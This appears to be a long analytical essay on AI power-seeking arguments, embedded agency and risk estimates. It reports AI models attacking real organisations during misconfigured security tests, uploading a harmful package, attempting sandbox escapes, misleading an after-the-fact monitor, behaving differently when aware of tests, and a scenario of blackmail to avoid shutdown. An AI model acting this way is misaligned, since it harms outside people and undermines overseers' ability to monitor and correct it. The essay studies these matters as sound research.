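An embedded agent has reasons to seek power that a detached agent lacks, most obviously that things can hurt it. In the hub case, the danger of being overwritten makes the hub less attractive, but it also gives the agent a reason to take control of the hub. Making the hub safe would be worth up to $p(M-A)$ to the agent, which averages $p/4$. If $p$, the chance of overwriting, were 0.4, the agent would give up as much as a tenth of the maximum reward, on average, to remove the danger.

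The strength of this reason depends on how others treat the agent. Cappelen and colleagues imagine people constantly destroying AIs and replacing them with better models, taking their work, and frustrating their goals. They think a desire for survival or power would be more likely to lead to catastrophe in such conditions.

Scarcity also gives embedded agents a reason to seek power. Thorstad's earlier paper describes a model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares in which a superintelligence uses resources across separate regions of the universe. It strips any region it doesn't care about if it can use the resources better elsewhere. Nothing in the model affects the superintelligence itself, so it never needs resources to maintain itself. A real system would need energy, chips and repairs as well as resources for its goal, which gives it more reason to compete for them. But scarcity does not make it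 care less about people, and it would have to care very little about them to strip the places where they live.

Limited computation can make options worthless to an agent that can't find them. Turner and colleagues describe two places an agent could go. One has two end states that are easy to find. The other has three, but only one is easy to find, and reaching either of the others requires picking a single action out of an astronomically large number. The agent has more power in the second place by their main definition, but if it has to search by trial and error, it can do more from the first. Gallow adds that a longer list of options takes more effort to consider. These limits could keep an agent from pursuing power it can't use, but they also give it a reason to learn more and get more computers.

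An agent that is uncertain about its later self has a reason for restraint that more hardware might not remove. If it gathers resources and then builds a smarter successor, that successor may use them for different goals. The agent might therefore put off improving itself until it understood how to keep its goals, which is the same problem its designers face. However, Gallow points out that an agent may be able to bind its future self, as Ulysses did by having himself tied to the mast. If it could do that reliably, $p$ would fall and the case for gaining power would become stronger again.

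Finally, an embedded agent lives among others and may need them. Gallow notes that having more options than others can cause resentment and competition. He adds that eliminating humans might leave an agent with fewer options, because dealing with other agents creates them. Tarsney points out that power isn't always zero-sum. Agents come into conflict when they want different things and won't give way, but if four friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with whatever any of the others suggested, all four have complete power over the toppings.

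States with conflicting goals often live in peace, partly because each fears the damage the others could do. Cappelen and colleagues accept the comparison with AI but reply that deterrence requires roughly comparable power, and humans may be unable to deter a much stronger AI. They also consider a world with many powerful AIs. In one simple model, each AI has an even chance of sharing human values, and all of them bargain peacefully. Humanity would then keep about half of the world's resources, whereas with a single AI it would have an even chance of losing everything. But the AIs might fight, or the hostile ones might still find it easy to destroy humanity.

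Most of these reasons for restraint weaken as an agent becomes more capable, because it can search more options, depends less on others and has less to fear from them. Embedding therefore gives more reason to expect cooperation from weak or moderately capable systems than from a system able to defeat humanity. The main exception is the agent's uncertainty about its later self, which could grow if each improvement changed the agent more than the last.

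### The timing problem

Gallow finds goal preservation the most plausible of the usual convergent goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require it. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality. They argue that abandoning a goal doesn't violate means-rationality, because the agent no longer has the goal by the time it stops working towards it.

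Southan and colleagues give the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. In a slightly simplified version from the LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, the job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints on the first day and doesn't press it. On the second day she no longer wants a blue wall, so she stops. They argue that she never fails to take the means to a goal she has at the time.

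A critic in that discussion replies that she fails on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. She still wants the wall to be blue then, and she knows it won't be unless she keeps wanting it. This reply is convincing if her goal is for the wall to end up blue, because that goal is about the second day regardless of what she wants by then. Another participant cites work by Everitt and colleagues, who conclude that an agent will resist changes to its goal if it judges the future by its current goal. Southan answers that an agent could judge by its current goal and still treat a later failure as irrelevant if it won't have the goal by then. That is possible, but the agent's goal would then be something like "a blue wall for as long as I want one", and people who fear AI usually have in mind goals without that condition.

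Southan agreed in the discussion that developers might well build AIs with self-protecting preferences, because humans have such preferences and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs without them. He added that this argument requires more assumptions than one that derives goal preservation from rationality alone. He argues that AIs wouldn't be instrumentally irrational if they abandoned their goals, but he doesn't predict that they will.

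The timing problem is about embedded agents, since nothing can change a detached agent's goal. But it does little to show that they would accept being switched off. In the hub case, suppose that the agent judges each outcome by whatever goal it has at the time, and that overwriting gives it a new goal with fresh random rewards. It would then go to the best of the three end states by its new goal, which is worth 3/4 on average. Going to the hub is worth $(1-p)M + \tfrac{3}{4}p$, and the chance of avoiding "off" is

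$$(1-p)\cdot\tfrac{3}{4} + p\cdot\tfrac{3}{4} = \tfrac{3}{4}$$

This agent has no reason to protect its goal, and it avoids being turned off exactly as often as the detached agent does. The timing problem matters more for retraining than for shutdown, because an agent that didn't mind getting a new goal would let people correct a bad one.

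## Whether present AI systems are separate from their environment

The arguments about power-seeking concern hypothetical agents, but companies now sell real ones, so we can check how separate these are from their environment. Most combine a language model, which only produces text, with ordinary software, called the runtime, that turns the text into actions.

### How a language-model agent works

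Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a program that keeps crashing.

1. The runtime assembles a prompt. It contains the programmer's request, a list of tools the model may use, and any notes from earlier work.
2. The model continues the prompt with more text. It may reason about the likely cause and then write a request in a fixed format, such as a request to open a certain file.
3. The runtime recognises the request, checks that its rules allow it, and opens the file.
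4. The runtime adds the file's contents to the prompt and runs the model again. The cycle repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the runtime reaches a limit.

The model can't open a file by itself, and it retains nothing from one cycle to the next except what the runtime feeds back to it. From the model's side, the cycle is much like AIXI's, in that the model outputs actions and receives observations.

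*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) calls the boundary between model and runtime the Cartesian cut. The name alludes to Descartes, but the paper offers it as a label for an engineering choice, "not as a metaphysical claim". AIXI's boundary separates the agent from the whole world, whereas the Cartesian cut separates pieces of software that all run on computers inside the world. The paper calls a system with this cut a "Cartesian agent", but in Demski and Garrabrant's terms it is an embedded agent.

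The paper contrasts this design with brains. Nervous systems evolved to control bodies, and prediction developed because it improved that control. Developers build language-model agents in the opposite order, first training a model to predict human-written text and only then connecting it to tools. This works well because the text records what people learned by acting, including their solutions and the mistakes they corrected. But a model that has mostly read about actions may misjudge what it can do or how to recover from failures. Training it on tasks with tools helps, but the model is still separate from its environment.

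Everything that passes between the model and its runtime has to become text, so a small change in how the runtime formats a prompt can change what the agent does. A badly designed runtime can also make a model look less capable than it is, so improving the runtime later may produce a much more capable agent, even if the model isn't retrained.

### Three designs

Developers can put control in different places, and *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* compares three designs.

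| Design | Where control lies | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded services | With people, who use the model for planning, checking or forecasting | People keep the authority to act | Persuasive or mistaken advice can still steer people, who may stop checking it |
| Cartesian agents | Split between the model and the runtime | Quick to build, and developers can record, limit or block actions | Sensitive to the runtime's details, and errors add up over long tasks |
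| Integrated agents | Mostly inside the trained system, including its memory and when it stops | Should adapt better when conditions change | Harder to inspect and restrain |

Yoshua Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI", which would explain the world and estimate probabilities instead of acting, is a bounded service. Robots that learn to turn camera images directly into movements are closer to integrated agents. They are less common than agents with a runtime, partly because they need a lot of data from acting in realistic surroundings, which is expensive to collect.

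According to the paper, the middle design is drifting towards the integrated one. When developers reward a model for completing long tasks with tools, it learns which tool to use, when to stop and how to recover from errors, which the runtime used to handle. Companies may also sell the model and runtime as one product, which hides the division between them from customers. The paper predicts that the drift will continue unless someone resists it, and that it will leave people with fewer places to intervene. That seems likely, since customers want agents that can finish long jobs without help.

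### A simulation with an internet connection

The boundary between an agent and its environment lets developers limit what the agent can reach, but only if they set the limits up correctly. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations without permission. In each test, a model had to find a secret on a fictional network. The prompt described everything as a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the internet accessible, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests had noticed.

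The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real, assumed that it was part of the exercise, and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept describing its surroundings as simulated.
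- An internal research model decided that it was in a copy of the entire internet. It later realised that its target was real and stopped.

In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as serious. The assessment also noted that the research model may have stopped by luck, because it usually continued the attack when researchers reran it from points in the transcript.

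In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the prompt had given the models some reason to think that everything was simulated. By September, it had changed its mind. It regretted relying on the models' own statements as evidence of what they believed, and concluded that they had explained away signs that it was real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no goals beyond those tasks and no attempts to evade oversight.

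Researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 each result from the original run by itself. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly done so about 1% of the time during the run. The researchers also reran the moment when Mythos 5 was about to settle on its plan, this time with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model said the internet might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the test environment in roughly 45% of them. Explicitly stating that the target was on the public internet always stopped the original plan, though in 22% of reruns the model then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

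Anthropic found no single root cause. It suggests that models may lean towards thinking they are in a simulation because many of their training environments are simulations.

A faulty setup can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

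In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, the prompt described a boundary that did not physically exist. This can't happen to AIXI, because its boundary is part of its definition. People have to set up and describe a real system's boundary, and they can get either part wrong. The damage the system can do depends on its actual connections.

Mythos 5 was in Emmy's position but treated the world like one of Alexei's games. Bensinger expected an agent with a Cartesian picture of itself to drop an anvil on its own head, whereas Mythos 5's mistake endangered other people. The comparison is loose because Mythos 5 was wrong about whether its surroundings were real, which is different from failing to see that it is a physical thing. Its task was also to break into something.

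The same incident includes a small example of instrumental convergence. Mythos 5 needed a phone number to open an account, so it tried to find money to pay for one, although its task had nothing to do with money. When that failed, it found a free alternative. It looked for money only as a step in that one task, which is far from trying to gain power.

The incidents also test how much safety the Cartesian cut offers. Anthropic's coding product has an "auto mode" that checks an agent's actions before they happen. Anthropic estimated that it would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, probably enough to prevent most of the harm, but only 7% of the research model's. A separate monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, would have flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When researchers hid the model's reasoning from the monitor, the figure rose to about 50%, because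 the reasoning had led the monitor to classify the activity as simulated and therefore allowed. Checks outside the model can help, but they rely on text from the model that can mislead them.

### The four marks of embedding

The Cartesian cut separates two parts of an agent, so we can't use it to judge whether the whole agent is separate from the world. Demski and Garrabrant's four differences between Alexei and Emmy are a better test.

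Within a session, a language-model agent has inputs and outputs almost as well defined as Alexei's. It takes in text and produces text, and the model itself stays the same. Over months, this separation breaks down. People publish text and code that models have written, and developers train later models on some of it and on some user conversations. What a model writes today can therefore influence its successors. Companies also run many copies of the same model at once, so when one copy responds to a situation in a certain way, the others will probably respond similarly.

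A model is clearly a tiny part of the world it describes, and its knowledge of that world mostly ends with its training data, which can cause odd mistakes. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 gave the year on the computers' clocks, 2026, as one reason for thinking its surroundings were staged, although the year was correct.

A model is also made of the same stuff as the things it acts on. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are stored in files on computers in a data centre, and an agent that can run code may be able to interfere with the software meant to restrain it. Anthropic gave its models programming tasks that they could finish only by crossing the boundary of their sandbox, the restricted area where an agent is supposed to work. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in about 60% of runs, while the newer Mythos 5.1 never tried. Trying to leave a sandbox is still far from rewriting one's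 own weights. In July, Anthropic reported that none of the models in the first three incidents had copied itself elsewhere.

Present systems differ most from Emmy in their ability to improve themselves. An agent can save notes for later, but its weights normally stay fixed while people use it. Models do a growing share of the work on their successors, but this is self-improvement only if the successor counts as the same agent. Emmy can also reason about what she is and how she works, and the evidence on whether models can do this is mixed.

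### What models know about their situation

Researchers call this kind of knowledge situational awareness. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* defines it as the ability to work out and apply information about the setting in which a model is running. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) divides it into five levels:

1. The system can identify itself as an AI.
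2. It can tell different settings apart, such as a test and real use.
3. It understands how its developers trained it and what they rewarded.
4. It reasons about how its outputs will affect its own future, including whether people will modify it or keep using it.
5. It predicts its own behaviour and knows the limits of its reasoning.

An agent that resists being switched off because it would lose future rewards needs something like the fourth level. *The Reasoning Trap* says current models have a robust form of the first level and an emerging form of the second. Most of the recent measurements concern the second level, because a model that can recognise a safety test might behave well only during the test.

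In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the person seemed to need the answer, and used the replies to score how much the transcript looked like a test. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random test transcript gets a higher score than a random transcript of real use. Guessing gives 0.5. The models got between 0.76 and 0.89, so even the best ranked about one pair in nine the wrong way round. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors.

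These scores probably exceed what models would do unprompted, as the researchers point out. Mythos 5, for example, recognised real evidence far more often when asked about it than during its own run. AUROC also measures only how well a model ranks transcripts, so a model could rank them all correctly and still call every one a test, which is close to the mistake Mythos 5 made. Writing style affects the results too. Which model had produced a transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, when it should have made no difference.

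Models carry some information about whether a prompt is a test, even when nobody asks for it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of six openly available models, with an AUROC above 0.7. This doesn't establish that the models use the information.

There are signs that the newest ones do. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, then added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but cut the previous version's, Fable 5.1's, only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

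Anthropic's own audit of the related model Mythos 5.2 used tools that read a model's internal activity. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the auditors linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

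Telling a test from real use is only a small part of what Emmy knows about herself. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested more of this self-knowledge in 18 models from 2024 and 2025, using 14,381 questions. Some questions tested whether a model knew which problems it could solve, or could recognize its own writing. In others, it had to choose a plan that something like itself could carry out, such as persuading people with thoughtful messages rather than physical attractiveness. Thirty-six people also answered 153 of the questions. The best model scored 66.8 out of 100, about the same as a group of engineers (66.7) and higher than PhD students (65.8) and high-school students (62.7). The median model scored 57.9. But these totals include understanding other people and planning, and most models scored well below humans at judging their own thinking and knowledge.

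It is also unclear how much of this is self-knowledge. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls the evidence on situational awareness conflicted. A model may recognise a public test because it saw that test in training, or describe its own behaviour by repeating the kinds of things people write about AI. The review also notes that models failed the situational awareness tasks that Phuong and colleagues set in 2025, and it rates that work's methods highly. Newer models might pass those tasks.

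There is less evidence about the fourth level. Cappelen and colleagues cite a case in which a version of Claude tried to blackmail its supervisor in response to the prospect of being shut down, but people had written that scenario for it. None of the measurements above tests whether a model keeps track of threats to itself over a long task when nobody points them out, or whether it understands that it depends on particular machines.

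### Which critics the facts support

Critics are right that no real AI system exists outside the world. Present agents run on physical machines and are much smaller than their world. Their effects extend far beyond the current conversation, and some may influence the training of later models. A theorem that assumes a perfectly fixed boundary between agent and environment therefore describes these agents only approximately, and most accurately within a single session.

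Critics who say that today's agents are detached from their environment have a weaker case. Jaeger is right that engineers keep software separate from hardware, and the Cartesian cut also separates the model from the software that acts for it. The paper's claim that models trained on text predict the results of their own actions poorly partly supports Rao's doubts about such models. But these are facts about how engineers build and train agents, and they did not stop a model that only produces text from putting a harmful package on 15 other people's computers.

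Bensinger replied to the critics that the dangerous agents would be embedded in their environment and would understand that they were. Present agents are embedded, but they only partly understand it. They can often tell a test from real use if someone asks, yet may ignore the difference while they work. This makes them less likely to protect themselves in the deliberate way that the extinction argument describes. They can still do damage, as Mythos 5 did while insisting that nothing around it was real.

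## How much the objections should change an estimate of risk

An objection to the argument's picture of an agent lowers the probability of catastrophe only if it makes some step of the argument less likely. We can trace this effect through Carlsmith's six premises, because in 2021 he gave each one a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability in 2021 |
|---|---|
| 1. People can build capable, planning systems that understand power | 65% |
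| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones | 40% |
| 4. Some seek power in unintended ways and do great damage | 65% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity loses power | 40% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

These multiply to about 5.1%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10% without giving new figures for the separate premises. He had never considered the numbers stable. His best guess varied between 1% and 10% with his mood, and when he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%. The calculations below are therefore useful for comparing objections but not for forecasting.

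### Lowering the premises

The risk estimate is the product of the premises' probabilities, so cutting any one of them by a quarter cuts the estimate by a quarter. A drop of ten percentage points therefore matters more when the starting probability is low. Lowering premise 3 from 40% to 30% cuts the estimate by a quarter, while lowering premise 2 from 80% to 70% cuts it by an eighth.

The cuts in the next table are illustrative. The cut for Bennett's objection is small because he hasn't shown that his upper bound on intelligence is near the human level. The other cuts are fairly generous to the critics.

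| Objection | Premises lowered | New total |
|---|---|---|
| Software superintelligence is ill-defined | 1 (65% to 60%) | 4.7% |
| Intelligence depends on its surroundings | 1 (65% to 55%), 5 (40% to 30%) | 3.3% |
| Machines lack the agency of living things | 1 (65% to 55%), 4 (65% to 45%) | 3.0% |
| The case for power-seeking assumes detached agents | 3 (40% to 30%), 4 (65% to 45%) | 2.7% |
| All four, with the lowest figure for each premise | 1, 3, 4 and 5 | 1.7% |

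These objections bear most on premise 4, about power-seeking. Lowering the probability of that premise alone to 45% reduces the total to 3.6%, a larger drop than any other single cut in the table produces. But to bring the total below 0.1% without changing any other premise, a critic would have to lower it to about 1.3%. That would mean being almost sure that none of these systems would seek power on a harmful scale, even if safe ones were much harder to build.

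The hub example in the discussion of power-seeking suggests a smaller change. There, a 20% chance that an agent's goal would be overwritten reduced its probability of avoiding "off" from 75% to 70%. If premise 4 fell in the same proportion, the total would be 4.8%. Real systems may not follow this toy model, but it shows that a correct objection can have little effect on the estimate.

Premise 2 most directly concerns whether anyone needs agents. Carlsmith gave it a 20% chance of being false, mainly because groups of specialised systems, or networks that don't plan, might do most of the work. Since then, companies have built and sold agents that plan and carry out long tasks, which makes the premise more likely to be true. AI's progress has also made premise 1 more likely. If both premises were certain, Carlsmith's other figures would give a risk of 9.9%, and using the critics' lowest figures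 for premises 3, 4 and 5 would lower that to 3.8%. Progress since 2021 could therefore cancel much of the reduction from the objections.

### Why the product can mislead

Multiplying the probabilities of separate premises can count the same objection twice. Suppose there is an even chance that some objection to agency is right. If it is, premises 3 and 4 each have a 20% chance of being true, and if it isn't, each has a 60% chance. Each premise then has an average probability of 40%, and multiplying the averages gives 16%. But the chance that both are true is the average of 4% and 36%, which is 20%. The product of the averages is too low because, if premise 3 is true, the objection is probably wrong, which raises the probability of premise 4 from 40% to 50%.

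The last two rows of the table probably contain this mistake and so overstate the effect of the critics' objections, since they lower premises 3 and 4 for much the same reason. Carlsmith warns that people may find it hard to imagine fully accepting the earlier premises when they judge a later one. He also suspects that adding premises lowers the total artificially, because people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability. As a check, he compressed the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak confirmation, because he had tried to keep the two versions consistent.

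The product also leaves out other routes to catastrophe. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit his premises, and he excludes catastrophes in which AI gives power to the wrong people. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* estimates that an existential catastrophe is about as likely if humans keep control of advanced AI as if they lose it. If other routes, such as misuse or gradual disempowerment, add an independent risk of 5%, the overall risk is about 10%. Accepting all four objections then lowers the overall risk by a third, to 6.6%, while it lowers the risk from the power-seeking route alone by two thirds.

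Even a proof that AI will never become very powerful might not rule out some of these routes. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh compares the gradual collapse in Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) to a financial crisis, which no single bank is powerful enough to cause. A limit on what each AI system can do would not prevent such a collapse.

### Starting from survival

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) start instead from the ways humanity could survive. It survives if scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, if people ban the research, if the goals of powerful AI keep it from destroying humanity, or if people can reliably detect and disable any system that aims to do so. The risk is the probability that all four fail, where the probability of each failure is estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed.

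Giving each a 50% chance of success produces a risk of 6.25%. The risk is about 66% with 10% each and 0.01% with 90% each, a 6,561-fold difference. Most objections about agency would raise the chance of a scientific barrier or of harmless goals. For example, raising the chance of harmless goals from 50% to 70% would lower the risk from 6.25% to 3.75%.

In *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, Dung (2025) points out that this method gives too high a figure if it overlooks ways to survive. For example, many powerful AIs with bad goals might keep one another in check without human oversight. Multiplying the premises of an argument for catastrophe gives too low a figure, because it overlooks other ways to be destroyed. Dung therefore proposes using the first figure as an upper bound and the second as a lower bound. Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt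 that they have missed much.

The proposal is sensible, but the bounds are only as reliable as the guesses behind them. They also have to cover the same outcomes and period. Carlsmith's figure runs to 2070 and excludes misuse, while the survival calculation covers a few thousand years and includes it, so we can't conclude that the risk lies between 5.1% and 6.25%.

### Mixing embedded and detached agents

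The objection that the argument describes only detached agents needs a different calculation, because its effect depends on what kind of system people will build. Let $q$ be the probability that advanced systems are embedded in the relevant sense. Then

$$R = qR_E + (1-q)R_D$$

where $R$ is the overall risk, $R_E$ is the risk if the systems are embedded and $R_D$ is the risk if they are not.

Every real system is physically part of the world, so $q$ would be 1 if "the relevant sense" required only that. Here the phrase means that events can damage or change a system's reasoning and goals enough to make conclusions about detached agents unreliable. A system that works in short sessions and never changes might count as detached for this purpose.

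The table uses two sets of made-up numbers. A critic might say that embedded systems are fairly safe, with $R_E$ at 1% and $R_D$ at 10%. Someone who agrees with Bensinger might set $R_E$ at 10% and $R_D$ at 2%. In each case, an objection then halves the risk from detached agents and doesn't change the risk from embedded systems.

| $q$ | Critic's numbers, before and after | Bensinger-style numbers, before and after |
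|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% to 5% | 2% to 1% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% to 3% | 6% to 5.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.9% to 1.4% | 9.2% to 9.1% |
| 1 | 1% to 1% | 10% to 10% |

The objection matters less as $q$ rises and makes no difference when $q$ is 1, so the more certain critics are that all real AI is embedded, the less they gain by finding faults in the theory of detached agents. With the critic's numbers, the risk is low when $q$ is high only because $R_E$ is 1%, and the critic has to defend that figure separately. They could argue that embedded agents can't trust their later selves to keep their goals, or that embedded agents will need other agents.

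Critics can reasonably reply that nobody ever estimated $R_E$ independently, and that people assumed embedded agents would behave like the ones in the theorems. If so, undermining the theorems should lower $R_E$ too. An objection that halves both risks halves the total, whatever $q$ is. How far $R_E$ should fall depends on how much of the evidence for it came from the theorems rather than from other sources, such as the behaviour of trained models.

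The formula produces an average, which may hide how the risk is distributed. With the critic's numbers and $q$ at 0.9, there is a 90% chance that the risk is only 1%, although the average is 1.9%. Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, argues that averages mislead when people are uncertain about probabilities across several orders of magnitude. He estimates the risk from out-of-control AI at about 1.6% and thinks it is more likely than not to be below 3%. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention still needs the average, because it includes the less likely and more dangerous cases.

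### Assessments of the wider debate

Philosophers have mostly assessed arguments other than the ones about agency. Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed three that are popular in the media and concluded that none gives a compelling reason to discount existential risk. Besides the argument that people could intervene at checkpoints, they considered two others:

- Talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. They found little evidence of this. California's governor, for example, signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk.
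- AI is dangerous only because of human failings such as carelessness and malice, so dealing with those would be enough. They reply that separate research teams might each act reasonably and still create something dangerous when others combined their results. If every such case counts as a human failing, the claim is true of all technology and offers no guidance.

The distraction argument is about where attention should go, so it would not change an estimate of risk even if it were sound. None of the three arguments is about what an agent is, so their failure doesn't count against Chollet's or Jaeger's objections.

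In more recent work, Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, at least 5% or so. They argue that someone who is 80% confident that AI will never become extremely powerful must also be at least 75% confident that humanity would survive if it did, to keep the risk at or below 5%. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, decline to give a number. They argue that every step from a failure to a permanent catastrophe needs its own evidence, and that blocking one route is weak evidence about overall risk until someone has examined the others. They also hold that people who predict extinction must explain why scattered populations would fail to survive or adapt, which an argument about power-seeking alone does not do.

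### The burden of proof

Most of the objections about agency are undercutting objections, so even if they succeed, they don't show that catastrophe won't happen. Whether they give a reason to think the risk is low depends partly on who has the burden of proof. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* holds that building superintelligence leads to catastrophe. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that this could be the main claim of a case or an objection to the claim that an AI will be safe enough. If it is the main claim, its defenders have to establish it. If it is an objection, they only have to raise a serious doubt, and the people who say the system is safe have to answer it.

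The best case for treating the risk as low starts from the fact that the prediction is only one of countless ways the future could go, and most detailed stories about the future turn out to be wrong. Carlsmith has this doubt about his own argument, and he adds that he discusses it mostly with people who already worry about AI. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* observes that governments have to set priorities among speculative dangers and don't worry much about alien invasions. If the main argument for a danger fails, governments may reasonably go back to treating it like other speculative dangers.

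Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, adds that people who predict destruction should explain how it would happen. Countries have conflicting goals and seek power, but this alone doesn't show that they will destroy humanity. A warning about nuclear war is more convincing because the person giving it can name the weapons and describe the people who control them. Svarc says arguments about AI should meet the same standard and, much like Thorstad, says that pointing to a general tendency to seek power isn't enough.

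The best argument on the other side is that survival needs an explanation too. Nobody has lived alongside machines more capable than humans, so "nothing terrible will happen" is also a prediction about something new. Cappelen and colleagues argue that people confident of survival rely on unexamined assumptions, and that stories of survival can be as speculative as stories of destruction. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, similarly call it a mistake to conclude from our ignorance about AI that we needn't worry. The comparison with aliens is also weak in one respect, because companies are spending huge sums to build more capable AI.

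Dung seems right that neither side can treat its view as the default. Suppose two people have heard the extinction argument and put the risk at 5%. Without the argument, one would have said 0.5% and the other 3%. If an objection completely removes the argument's support, they should return to those figures. If they are only 70% sure that it does, they should say about 1.9% and 3.6%. The objection is therefore a reason to think the risk is lower than it seemed, but whether the risk is low depends on other evidence.

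The starting figures are hard to defend because, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes, there is no standard way to calculate them. Asking AI for an estimate does not solve this problem. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked language models a question from a 2023 survey of experts, but the models learned from what people had written, so their answers are hardly independent evidence.

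A low estimate would not settle what governments should do, either. The precautionary principle is roughly the rule that decision-makers should avoid policies with a high enough likelihood of very serious harm. Vredenburgh argues that which policies it rules out depends on how many decisions are considered together. If each of 100 new AI systems carried an independent 0.05% risk of catastrophe, a regulator who assessed them one at a time might approve them all, although their combined risk would be nearly 5%.
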